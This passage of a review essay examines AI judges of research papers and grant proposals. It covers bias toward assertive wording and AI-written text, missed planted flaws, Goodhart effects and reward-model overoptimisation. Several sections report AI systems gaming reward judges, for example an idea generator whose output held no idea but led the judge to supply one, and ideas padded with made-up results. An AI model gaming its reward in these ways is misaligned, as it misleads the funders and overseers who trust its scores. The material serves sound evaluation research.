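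*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion about prestige. Two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral Large, reviewed 165 submissions to ICLR 2026 with no affiliation, a prestigious one or an obscure invented one, and Alharbi found no effect of author identity. But Qwen's average score was 7.44 with the prestigious affiliations and 7.38 with the obscure ones, and Pixtral's averages were 7.13 and 7.08. These gaps of 0.8 and 0.7 per cent are about the same size as the penalty that Howell and colleagues detected with far more responses, so the two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

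Alharbi's models also responded to very little else. Without figures, their average scores stayed between 7.0 and 7.2 for groups of papers that human reviewers had scored between 3.4 and 6.8. Scores that vary this little leave little room for any bias to appear.

A fuller description of the author may have more effect than an affiliation. In *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*, Sajeva and Merialdo (2026) had four models score 500 abstracts with and without an invented CV, and 1,000 abstracts with and without a famous researcher's name. Weak CVs lowered scores more consistently than strong CVs or famous names raised them. The smallest model, Llama 3 8B, was the least affected. However, many abstracts already had top marks, so they looked for rises among the lowest-scoring tenth and for falls among the highest-scoring tenth. Extreme scores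 tend to move back towards the average when anything in the prompt changes, so the CVs may not have caused some of the movement.

Removing names may not be enough to hide an author's identity. GPT-4o-mini identified who wrote six of the ten articles in Howell and colleagues' study, apparently from earlier drafts and press coverage, until the researchers reworded the titles and abstracts. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) describes a study in which ChatGPT, without seeing any author details, slightly favoured papers with male first authors relative to a stand-in for expert scores. This correlation doesn't show what the model was responding to, since men and women may write about different topics.

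### Assertive and cautious wording

Li, Wang and colleagues ran the most thorough test of how wording affects AI scores. They had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite 120 ICLR 2026 submissions of widely varying quality along six dimensions, in two directions for each. For example, one version might present the paper's novelty assertively and another cautiously. They told the models to keep the methods, reported values and findings. Five AI reviewers then scored the originals and the rewrites on ICLR's ten-point scale. The table shows the average change in score from the original.

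| What the rewrite changed | Stronger version | Weaker version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on the evidence | +0.29 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Assertiveness about novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 | 0.54 |
| Breadth of the claims | +0.14 | −0.29 | 0.43 |
| Prominence of the contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 | 0.14 |
| Technical formality | +0.14 | +0.03 | 0.11 |
| Complexity of vocabulary and sentences | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.01 |

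For novelty and breadth, the gap comes mostly from lower scores for cautious wording. The version that emphasised the evidence was 13 percentage points more likely than its opposite to score at least 6 (a weak acceptance). Li, Wang and colleagues also tried a stricter prompt, telling the reviewers not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. This lowered scores by 1.36 points on average but did not reliably reduce the effect of wording. The average gap for evidence was larger under the strict prompt (0.72) than under the standard one (0.46).

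The size of the effect depended on the reviewer. For GPT-5.5 under the standard prompt, the gap was 0.28 for evidence and 0.16 for novelty, compared with averages of 0.46 and 0.47 across all five reviewers. Some rewrites may also have changed the meaning, because the two rewriting models could alter captions, tables and the interpretation of results, and the automatic checks covered only things like citations, equations and code.

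Clarity doesn't seem to explain these score changes, because plainer vocabulary and simpler sentences made almost no difference. If it did, the changes would be easier to justify, since clear writing is arguably part of good research. The reviewers also rated presentation, soundness and contribution separately. Changing the emphasis on evidence or novelty affected soundness and contribution more than presentation, even though the experiments were meant to stay the same. Part of the evidence effect is defensible, because a reviewer may overlook a result that the author hardly mentions. The penalty for cautious claims is harder to defend, since the evidence often calls for caution.

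### Papers written by AI

In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI judges prefer AI-written papers. They collected 100 human-written ICLR submissions on ten topics and had DeepSeek models write papers from the same keywords. A simulated review committee, also running on a DeepSeek model, then scored them all. The AI-written paper scored higher in 66 per cent of the pairs and the human one in 26 per cent, with the rest tied. At a pass mark of 6 out of 10, the committee passed 78 per cent of the AI papers and 49 per cent of the human ones. Judges based on GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 showed the same preference.

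The AI papers reported experiments that nobody had run. Real experiments would have taken too long, so the system predicted the results and wrote up its predictions. A reviewer who sees only the text can't always tell invented results from real ones. Still, a preference for these papers can hardly reflect sounder evidence, because they had no real results.

Human annotators compared 15 of the pairs with the largest score differences, in which the AI judge gave the AI papers an average of 6.5 and the human papers 5.68. The annotators chose the human paper 56.7 per cent of the time and the AI paper 33.3 per cent. If two people judged each pair, that is 17 votes to 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The votes don't support the AI judge's preference, but they are too few to show that people prefer the human papers.

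This comparison changes the science along with the style, so it doesn't isolate the effect of style. A second experiment in *LLM-REVal* comes closer to doing so. An AI model polished the human-written papers paragraph by paragraph while preserving the content. After it had polished 40 per cent of the text, the average score had risen from 5.69 to 5.94. The gain is modest, but many of the papers were close to the pass mark.

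The simulation also gave lower scores to human papers about risks, bias and limitations. About 5 per cent of the human papers still failed after five rounds of revision, although ICLR's real reviewers had given such papers middling scores and the conference had accepted one of them. This evidence is only a correlation based on keywords. If it holds up, it would show a bias against a kind of research, which rewriting could not remove because a paper's subject is not a surface feature.

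### Flaws planted in sound papers

The second kind of test asks whether a judge notices when the science gets worse. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, applied it to 133 published AI papers. A language model damaged the reasoning in one of three ways:

- It overstated a finding, for example by turning a correlation into a causal claim.
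- It added a conclusion that none of the experiments supported.
- It changed or weakened a result so that the paper's conclusion no longer followed.

For comparison, the researchers made versions with harmless changes, such as British spelling or extra white space. In total, they had 391 flawed versions and 540 harmless ones. Human checkers looked at a sample and judged that about 90 per cent of the flawed edits damaged the paper's soundness.

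Twelve automatic reviewers then reviewed the papers. None gave the flawed versions significantly lower scores, more negative comments or more discussion of soundness than the harmless versions. To check that the method could detect a difference, Dycke and Gurevych also tested an artificial reviewer that was given each flaw in advance, mentioned it and lowered the score, and the difference was clear. The harmless edits did change the real reviews considerably. When two versions of a paper differed only in such edits, their reviews shared only 27 to 57 per cent of their points, depending on the reviewer.

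Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 of the ICLR papers, each contradicted by something else in the same paper. The two models found 12.1 per cent of them. Adding an instruction to cross-check the numbers and figures raised this to 22.2 per cent. With the ordinary prompt, neither model detected any of the reversed trends, such as a claim that accuracy falls with depth when the tables show it rising. About half of the reviews written without access to the figures described them anyway.

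Newer systems find far more errors than these older models. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 caught 71, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 52, and all the systems tested caught 93 between them. Litvak also cites *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), where the best result was 71.6 per cent of the errors planted in papers from eight fields, including mathematics and genomics. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), three leading models given the same prompt differed by about 50 percentage points in the share of errors they detected, so one model's result is a poor guide to another's.

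Opus 4.8 also wrote the reviews that beat those of well-paid experts in King and Worthington's comparison. A review can evidently be better than a good human one and still miss about half of the planted errors. The seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak deleted the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without it, readers can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked, but no system flagged the omission. Litvak did not measure false alarms, and GPT-5.5's best run produced 512 comments for its 71 hits.

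The newer tests check whether a review mentions an error, but a judge could mention a fatal error and still give a high score. Dycke and Gurevych measured scores, but with older models. It is therefore still unclear how much a planted flaw lowers the score given by a leading model of late 2026.

### Flaws planted in grant proposals

Thorne, James and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, adapted the method to six real proposals to the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the British council behind some of Yusuf's data. They designed 42 changes that each made a proposal worse in one respect, then had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, review the altered proposals in three ways: reading the whole proposal at once, reading it section by section, and simulating a panel of five reviewers with different priorities.

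Overall, the reviews criticised about a fifth of the planted flaws. Reading section by section worked best, while the simulated panel did no better than a single reading. The model caught 41 per cent of the alignment flaws, which concern a proposal's fit to the funding call, and about a third of the funding flaws, such as inflated budgets. It caught only about a tenth of the competency flaws, such as missing key staff, and 6 per cent of the clarity flaws.

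The alignment figure is less impressive than it looks, because Thorne and colleagues made those changes to the call document, not the proposal. They suspect that the model's training data included many such calls, so an unusual one stood out. The model might not detect a proposal that doesn't fit an ordinary call.

The model never flagged unexplained acronyms, probably because it could work out what they meant, although experienced EPSRC reviewers had complained about them several times when they read the original proposals. More serious clarity flaws made the description of the methods vaguer, which makes it harder for a reviewer to judge whether the project would work. A model that fills in such gaps itself may credit the applicant with a plan that isn't in the proposal. This is a different problem from rewarding polish, so an AI judge can overlook missing detail as well as give too much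 weight to confident wording.

Scores for the same version also varied a lot between runs. When the AI read the whole proposal at once, differences between versions accounted for only about 14 per cent of the variation in scores. Reading section by section raised this to 50 per cent. The study covered one model family and six proposals from a single computer science department, so its detection rates are rough.

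### Retracted articles

Retracted articles contain real problems instead of errors planted by researchers. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) describes a test in which ChatGPT 4o-mini wrote 6,510 quality reports on 217 articles that had been retracted or were otherwise in doubt. None of the reports mentioned the retraction or the concerns about reliability.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Journals retract some papers because the authors invented data or copied images, which a careful reader might not detect from the text alone, so the test partly measures whether the model remembers news about a paper. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) found that the opposite error was rare. Models given the full text of articles that journals had not retracted called them retracted in 0.11 per cent of clear answers, and in one case invented an official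 notice. Three articles in this set turned out to have the word "RETRACTED" in their titles. The models recognised them in eight of nine attempts, and the ninth answer said that nothing in the title or abstract indicated a retraction.

### Comparison with human reviewers

Human reviewers have many of the same biases. Howell and colleagues cite a randomised trial at a leading economics journal, in which hiding authors' identities lowered the acceptance rate for authors from top-ranked institutions. But Howell and colleagues say they can't tell whether the model amplifies, mirrors or reduces this human bias towards prestige, because no human reviewers assessed the same manuscripts under the same invented names.

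Most of the other experiments lack the same comparison. Li, Wang and colleagues did not show their rewritten papers to human reviewers, and neither Litvak nor Dycke and Gurevych measured how many of the planted flaws people would catch. Busy reviewers would surely miss some of them. The people who assessed the AI's comments for Thorne and colleagues considered most of them valid, but the study did not test whether people would have found the planted flaws. The direct comparison in *LLM-REVal* used 15 pairs.

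Alharbi's contrast between flat AI scores and widely spread human scores is partly circular. The study grouped most of the papers by their human scores, so those scores were bound to differ between groups. The flat AI scores do show that the two models barely tracked human opinion. The evidence on prestige and wording shows that AI judges respond to surface features, but not that they do so more than the people they might replace.

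### How a useful sign can reverse

A surface feature can be a helpful clue for years and then become misleading, even if the judge doesn't change. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in the complexity of scientific writing. They collected 2.1 million natural and social science preprints from three archives and used word patterns in abstracts to identify papers whose authors had probably used AI.

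They measured complexity with the Flesch Reading Ease score, whose usual formula is

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word).

A text with 20 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word scores about 60, while one with 30 words per sentence and 2 syllables per word scores about 7. Kusumegi and colleagues reversed the score's sign, so a higher number means more complex writing. As a proxy for quality, they checked whether each preprint from 2023 onwards had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

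More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers written without AI, but with a lower chance among AI-assisted papers in all three archives. Promotional language showed the same reversal. The reversal also appeared in the scores that human reviewers gave to 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, which makes it less likely that the result merely reflects how long journals take to publish.

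Kusumegi and colleagues suggest that complex prose used to be a rough sign of care and command of a subject, because it took effort to produce. A language model can now write it about anything, which explains why the sign would lose its value, but not why it would come to suggest the opposite. Perhaps authors with weaker results leave more of the writing to the model. The study doesn't establish the cause, and its detector probably misses authors who heavily edit the AI's text.

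An invented example shows what this can do to a judge. Suppose a judge prefers the more complex of two papers, and that this is the better paper in 60 per cent of pairs written without AI but in only 40 per cent of AI-assisted pairs. If a share *p* of the pairs is AI-assisted, the judge is right with probability

0.6(1 − p) + 0.4p = 0.6 − 0.2p.

The judge's accuracy falls to 50 per cent when half of the pairs are AI-assisted, and lower when more of them are. This can happen without anyone trying to fool the judge, although authors who revise their papers to suit it would speed up the change.

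The general-purpose reviewers in Li, Wang and colleagues' experiment hardly responded to complex vocabulary, so this reversal may not affect them much. It is a greater risk for judges trained on past citations or journal decisions, most of which concern papers written before AI assistance was common. Such a judge could have learned to treat complex writing as a good sign, and would keep doing so until someone retrained it on newer papers. Human reviewers face the same problem, and Kusumegi and colleagues expect that some will rely more on authors' reputations and institutions instead.

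## What happens when a learned score is optimised too far

A judge that rewards confident wording makes a limited error as long as authors write as they always have, but the error can grow once somebody tries to raise the score. Overoptimisation means pushing a proxy so far that it keeps rising while what it is meant to measure stalls or falls. It is one form of Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

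### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

The law covers several different mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four, which often occur together.

The regressional effect arises because choosing high scores also means choosing lucky ones. Suppose a proposal's score is its merit plus random noise, and both follow bell curves. The expected merit of a proposal with score *x* is then

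average merit + (*x* − average score) × Var(merit) / (Var(merit) + Var(noise)).

If merit and noise vary equally, a proposal that scores four points above average is probably only about two points better than average. A funder that takes the scores literally will be disappointed by its winners. But the proposal with the higher score is still more likely to be the better one, so stricter selection keeps helping. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this kind of error as the easiest to deal with, since anyone who knows how noisy the scores are can discount them.

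The extremal effect occurs when selection reaches cases where the old relationship between score and merit no longer holds. For example, a judge might have learned from papers with two to ten experiments, among which more experiments usually meant better work. An AI agent can now produce a paper with 300 small experiments. The judge has no data on what such a paper is worth and may simply extend the old trend. *Embedded Agency* points out that this effect is harder to anticipate because the change can be sudden.

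The causal effect occurs when someone acts on a feature that accompanies merit but doesn't produce it. Authors who know their field well tend to cite more of it. If a journal responds by requiring at least 80 references, reference lists will get longer, but authors won't know any more. The length of a list will also become less useful as a sign of knowledge.

The adversarial effect requires another party with its own goals. For example, an applicant who knows which model the funder uses could write twenty drafts and submit the one the model scores highest.

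*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that this classification's "adversarial" category is too broad and that the regressional effect isn't really what the original law was about. The second objection matters in practice because, with bell-curve noise alone, merit never falls as the score rises. Overoptimisation can reduce merit only if another mechanism is at work or the errors follow a different distribution.

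### The gold-model experiment

To observe overoptimisation, researchers need to know the true quality of a very large number of outputs, and human ratings are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by letting a model define the truth. Their experiment at OpenAI worked as follows:

1. A reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, took the place of human raters. Its score counted as true quality by definition.
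2. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with the one it scored higher. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from these labels and became the proxies.
3. A separate language model wrote answers, and the researchers optimised them for a proxy's score. They tracked the gold score but never used it in the optimisation.

They optimised in two ways. The first was best-of-*n* selection, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the one the proxy scores highest is kept. The second was reinforcement learning, which was also used to train Scientific Judge.

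To measure how far optimisation had gone, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the answers are distributed as they were at the start and grows as the distribution moves away. For best-of-*n* it equals ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, and the gold score set to zero at the start, these formulas fitted the results:

- best-of-*n*: gold score = *d*(*a* − *b d*)
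- reinforcement learning: gold score = *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*)

The number *a* describes the early gain, and *b* describes how quickly the losses build up. Both depend on the proxy and the method. The values *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25 can illustrate what the best-of-*n* formula implies.

| Answers to choose from (*n*) | Distance (*d*) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2 | 1.00 |
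| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

The gold score peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) = 2. The first ten answers provide most of the gain at the peak, and losing a quarter of that gain takes about 150 times as many answers as reaching the peak. With the same *a* and *b*, the reinforcement learning formula would peak much later, at *d* = e³, or about 20. Reinforcement learning covers far more distance for the same gain, so the two methods can't be compared by *d*, and the later peak doesn't make it safer.

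Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results up to *n* = 1,000, and it still held when they checked it up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores and less overoptimisation. A larger language model gained less from optimisation because it performed better to begin with, but it did not overoptimise more.

Gao and colleagues link the number *a* partly to the regressional effect and attribute the eventual decline mainly to the extremal effect. They did not expect adversarial effects, because their GPT-3-family models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately. Today's models are far more capable, so the exact curves may no longer apply.

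The experiment treats the gold model as true by definition, so it also leaves out any difference between what raters reward and what people actually want. In research assessment, that difference would include the whole gap between citations and merit. A funder also has no gold score to watch. In the experiment, someone who saw only the proxy's score would have concluded that 22,000 answers were better than 147.

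### Newer reward models and judges

The rise and fall still occurs with newer models. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found it in school mathematics problems, where the correct answers are known. As the number of candidate answers grew, ordinary best-of-*n* selection became more accurate at first, then less accurate.

The decline isn't inevitable, however. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that for best-of-*n* and a family of similar methods, average true quality changes direction at most once as optimisation increases. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. If there is a peak, the paper's method can find it and stop there. But the method needs a set of outputs with both proxy and true scores, and true scores are easy to get for school mathematics but not for research.

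Judges can also fail less dramatically, by being too weak for selection to achieve much. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four candidate answers to each of 5,000 user prompts. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, but choosing the answer it scored highest achieved only 21 per cent of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have brought.

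Some prompts get good answers from every model, and others get poor ones. GPT-5 detected these differences between prompts, but they don't help in choosing between answers to the same prompt. Within a prompt, the correlation was only 0.27, and about two-thirds of comparisons were ties. ChatGPT's agreement with British departmental scores could be misleading for the same reason. A funder needs a judge that can rank the proposals within a single call.

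Part of the problem was the scoring format. On a different set of pairs, GPT-5 captured 61 per cent of the possible improvement when asked directly which of two answers was better, compared with 21 per cent when it scored each answer separately. Landesberg warns that direct comparison doesn't always help this much with more than two candidates.

The same weakness can appear when a system revises its work repeatedly. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) describes a system that transcribed 748 tables and then redid them eight times, using an AI judge's criticism to guide each attempt. Better versions appeared, but the judge's scores mostly failed to identify them.

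### Rare but very large errors

How a judge's errors are distributed can matter more than their average size. If they follow a bell curve, extreme errors are so rare that they hardly affect selection. A heavy-tailed distribution includes a few errors far larger than the rest, and strict selection favours the work whose scores those errors inflate.

Suppose a judge measures merit perfectly, except that one proposal in 1,000 happens to contain something that raises its score to the top regardless of merit. Suppose also that merit follows a bell curve. The table gives merit in standard deviations above the average.

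| Share of proposals funded | Share of winners that are flukes | Average merit of winners |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.74 |
| 5% | 2% | 2.03 |
| 1% | 10% | 2.43 |
| 0.2% | 50% | 1.68 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 0 |

Stricter selection improves the quality of the winners until about one proposal in a hundred wins, and then lowers it. At one in a thousand, the winners are no better than a random draw. Most funders accept a far larger share than that, so proposals that score highly by accident would do little harm. But if applicants learned what triggers the top score and one in twenty used it, they could take every place at a funder that accepts one in twenty.

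Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version of this result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error is independent of merit and its tail is sufficiently heavier than merit's, the average merit of everything above a threshold eventually falls back to that of the whole pool as the threshold rises. If the error has a very light tail and merit has no upper limit, average merit keeps rising. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) adds a worse case, in which the highest-scoring items tend to have less merit than those just below them.

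These outcomes are mathematically possible, but there is little sign that ordinary reward models behave this way. Kwa and colleagues examined two open models and found score distributions consistent with light tails. A search for high-scoring strings of text produced only small gains. But their more reassuring results assume that errors are independent of quality, and they doubt that this is true of real errors. The models were also small, and nobody seems to have run the same test on AI judges of research. A cap on scores, such as ten out of ten, limits the size of an error but doesn't prevent the flukes in the table from ranking first.

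### What penalties and panels achieve

Developers usually try to prevent overoptimisation by subtracting from the reward a penalty that grows with the KL divergence from the original model. This keeps the model's outputs close to the kind on which the reward model is reliable. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty only made the gold score level off earlier, as if they had stopped training sooner, though they cautioned that this could depend on their settings. Stopping sooner is useful if it happens before the gold score peaks, but the penalty doesn't indicate where that peak is.

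The penalty can fail completely when errors are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues showed that a model could then earn an arbitrarily high average reward by very rarely producing an extreme output, which adds almost nothing to the KL divergence. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that using a different measure of distance, the Rényi divergence, rules out unlimited reward inflation for a broad class of tails. This limits how much the proxy reward can be inflated, but does not guarantee that true quality improves.

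These methods penalise unfamiliar answers, which is a problem in research assessment because original research is unfamiliar. *From Curiosity to Caution* criticises an earlier method for rejecting better answers because they were slightly unusual. The results of its own method, also based on pessimism, kept improving as the number of candidates grew. This is encouraging, but the test used school mathematics problems, which have known answers, and a cautious judge loses little there by preferring conventional solutions.

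Another common defence is to average several judges. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse when this works. If *J* judges each have errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the error of their mean score has variance

σ² × (1/*J* + (*J* − 1)ρ/*J*).

Real judges make many of the same mistakes, so averaging the scores of nine judges reduces the error variance by less than the factor of nine that independent errors would give. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reported an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine language models, which made them worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. At this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than 2.6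 independent ones.

Disagreement between judges doesn't reveal the mistakes they share. Afrin and Shihab prove that scores alone can't separate a shared error from real quality, because an error common to all the judges looks exactly like a difference in quality. Telling them apart requires evidence other than the scores. The same is true of biases that human reviewers share.

Panels of judges help a little. In a test on school mathematics, a very small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem and five judges scored them. About 37 per cent of the problems had a correct answer among the 32. Choosing by the judges' average score gave a correct answer on 10 per cent of all the problems, compared with about 3 per cent for a random pick. The panel did 2.8 percentage points better than single judges on average and overstated the quality of the chosen answers less. None of the more elaborate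 ways of combining the scores reliably chose better answers than the plain average.

### Scientific Thinker

Tong and colleagues used their citation judge for exactly this kind of optimisation. They trained a second system, Scientific Thinker, to propose research ideas that Scientific Judge prefers:

1. The model reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper from 2025 and writes eight follow-up ideas, each in the form of a title and abstract.
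2. The 4-billion-parameter version of Scientific Judge compares every idea with every other, which takes 28 comparisons, and picks the one it expects to collect more citations.
3. An idea's reward is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins. An idea that wins five gets 0.71.
4. Reinforcement learning makes ideas with high rewards more likely.

Tong and colleagues trained Scientific Thinker on 4,000 papers and compared its ideas with those of the same model before training. Three other language models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, judged each pair by majority vote. The 30-billion-parameter version won 81.5 per cent of comparisons based on 200 new papers from the same months as the training papers, and 83.0 per cent of those based on later papers. The 4-billion version won 76.5 and 76.0 per cent. The larger version's average win rate against the three judging models' own ideas rose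 from 30.3 per cent before training to 54.2 per cent after.

This is good evidence that training did more than exploit the quirks of one small judge. The three models that voted took no part in the training, and their votes also indicated that the ideas had become more citable. If Scientific Thinker had only learned to use a phrase that Scientific Judge overrated, the other models would probably not have favoured it.

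This result is weaker evidence that citation data taught the system to have better ideas. The 30-billion system won 81.5 per cent of its contests when trained with Scientific Judge, and 73.0 per cent when Tong and colleagues replaced the judge with the same model before its citation training. Equal systems would each win half, so 23 of the 31.5 points of improvement came without any citation training. Most of the improvement seems to come from optimising for what language models in general expect to be cited.

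The voting models could also share errors with the judge used in training. They were asked the same question as Scientific Judge. If their errors are about as correlated as those in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, three of them are equivalent to about 1.7 independent models. Their majority vote was right on 84.4 per cent of the pairs in the citation test, but those were real papers with clear gaps in citations. Their accuracy is unknown on ideas written to score well with a judge, where the extremal effect would appear.

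Nobody carried out any of the ideas. The system had to write each one as the abstract of a paper, so it also made up results. In one published example, it proposed a new way to train language models, with the made-up result that the method found more correct answers in mathematics and coding. The model had also made up results before training. One of the voting models preferred the new idea partly because it was "better-branded", and another because the method seemed easier for other researchers to adopt, but neither reason bears on whether the method works.

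The study therefore can't show whether the true quality of Scientific Thinker's ideas was still rising or had passed its peak. That would require the equivalent of a gold score. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that AI evaluation may not reflect the ideas' real potential, and suggest carrying out some of the ideas.

Other projects that train models to produce research ideas have observed gaming directly. *Debate as Reward* (2026) reports numerous forms of it, including an output that contained no scientific idea but led the judge to supply one in its own reasoning. The developers responded by rewriting the judge's instructions and having several AI agents deliberate. *DeepInnovator* (2026) warns that models can exploit a judge's superficial preferences, and keeps the judge's score separate from its suggestions for improvement.

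Gu and colleagues, whose reward models learned the tastes of individual researchers, added a more direct safeguard to their idea generator. Another model rewrites each idea in neutral language before scoring so that persuasive wording alone doesn't raise the reward, though this can't correct a judge that overvalues a fashionable topic. The system also deducts points for ideas that repeat existing work, would matter little even if they succeeded, or are incoherent.

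### Choosing among human proposals

Unlike the developers of Scientific Thinker, a funder chooses among proposals that people have written and doesn't adjust the applicants thousands of times to raise their scores. Most of those proposals also resemble ones that judges have seen before, so the extremal effect should stay small.

But Manheim and Garrabrant note that selection alone can produce the regressional and extremal effects, and the results of Kwa and colleagues for a simple threshold don't involve training either. How much these effects matter depends on how strict the selection is. If a funder accepts a share *p* of proposals by score alone, the KL divergence between the winners and the whole pool is −ln *p*. If an AI judge alone picked the 34 winners from the "la Caixa" Foundation's 714 applications, the distance *d* would be 1.74. The gold score would still be rising at that point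 on the illustrative curve above. It would peak if the funder accepted one proposal in 55, and a quarter of the benefit would be lost if it accepted one in 8,100.

The curve for AI judges of research is unknown and could peak much earlier. Gao and colleagues also warn that KL divergence is a poor way to compare different kinds of optimisation. Still, the calculation suggests that a single funding round applies fairly mild optimisation pressure, and that a funder using a decent judge should worry more about ordinary errors than about a collapse.

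Applicants can add much more pressure. Suppose every applicant generates 100 drafts and submits the one that the funder's judge scores highest, and the funder then accepts one in twenty proposals. If the drafts varied as much as separate proposals do, the combined distance would be about 2.75, which is past the peak on the illustrative curve. But an applicant's drafts mostly share the same research plan and differ in how they present it, so choosing among them would change merit very little and mainly select wording that the judge overrates. How much an applicant could gain depends on how strongly the judge responds to wording.

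Checking the research itself reduces this pressure. You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, describe a model in which reviewers verify a share *q* of papers and judge the rest by proxies. If *r* is the variance of the proxy error divided by the variance of merit, their formula for the correlation between score and merit is

1 / √(1 + (1 − *q*)²*r*).

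With *r* = 1 and half of the papers checked, the formula gives a correlation of 0.89. This is too high because the formula treats every paper as half checked. The model assumes that reviewers fully check half the papers and don't check the others, so (1 − *q*) should not be squared, and the correlation is 0.82. With no checks, both versions give 0.71.

You et al. also predict that authors will put less effort into sound research as checks become rarer, and that this effort can eventually fall to zero. They call this outcome inevitable if the number of claims keeps growing while the capacity to check them stays the same. That capacity is unlikely to stay the same, since AI can run code and check proofs in addition to writing papers. The prediction also assumes that authors care only about their scores.

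## How researchers behave when a measure decides rewards

Many researchers change their behavior when money or promotion depends on a measure, though few care only about their scores. Most of the evidence predates AI judges and comes from natural experiments. In these, a government changes its rules, and analysts compare researchers' behavior before and after the change, or compare affected researchers with unaffected ones.

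### Australia's payments for publications

In 1995 the Australian government added publication counts to the formula it used to divide some research money among universities. An article in any peer-reviewed journal earned the same credit, regardless of its quality. Butler (2004) calculates in *What Happens When Funding Is Linked to Publication Counts?* that each article was worth A$761 to a university in 1996 and A$3,307 by 2002. In the 1990s the formula covered about 5 per cent of universities' main government grants, and publications counted for roughly a tenth of the formula, so only about half of one per cent of the grant depended on publications.

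The response was large for such a small share of the money. Butler divided the journals in the Science Citation Index into quarters by how often other papers cited their articles. The table shows how much Australian universities' share of the world's papers changed in each quarter of the journals, before and after the government began collecting publication counts in 1993.

| Journals | 1981–85 to 1988–92 | 1989–93 to 1996–2000 |
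|---|---|---|
| Most-cited quarter | −2% | +28% |
| Second quarter | −8% | +15% |
| Third quarter | +22% | +55% |
| Least-cited quarter | −4% | +100% |

There is fairly good evidence that the funding rules caused much of this growth. Australian hospitals, government agencies and the national research organisation CSIRO received no money under the formula, and the trend in their output did not change at that time. University output rose in every field. New universities accounted for less than a third of the increase, and staff numbers grew no faster than before. However, universities had to prove that a journal was peer-reviewed unless it was in the index, so some researchers may have moved their articles to indexed journals without writing more.

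Whether the quality of Australian research fell is much less certain. Butler reported in *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications* that Australia had fallen from sixth to tenth among 11 rich countries in citation impact. But the drop happened between 1988 and 1993, before the formula included publication counts, so the formula can't have caused it. Butler blamed a wider culture of evaluation, in which universities also divided money internally by publication counts.

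Van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandstrom (2017), in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?*, repeated the analysis over a longer period and rejected Butler's conclusion. They found that Australia's share of publications and the quality of its research both rose after the reforms, and that any effect of the funding on quality was positive.

A university can publish more papers in the least-cited journals while also producing more good research. Suppose it publishes 40, 30, 20 and 10 papers in the four quarters of journals, from most cited to least, and each number grows at the rate in the right-hand column. It would then publish 51 papers in the most-cited journals instead of 40, but their share of its output would fall from 40 to about 37 per cent, so its average paper would look worse.

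Butler had already replied that this defence missed the purpose of the formula, which was to distribute money by quality. In 1999 the government wrote that the measure had probably increased volume at the expense of quality, and proposed to drop it. The universities' representative body argued for keeping it, and the government gave way. More than half the universities, especially smaller ones, were getting an above-average share of their research money through publications, so they had good reason to defend the measure.

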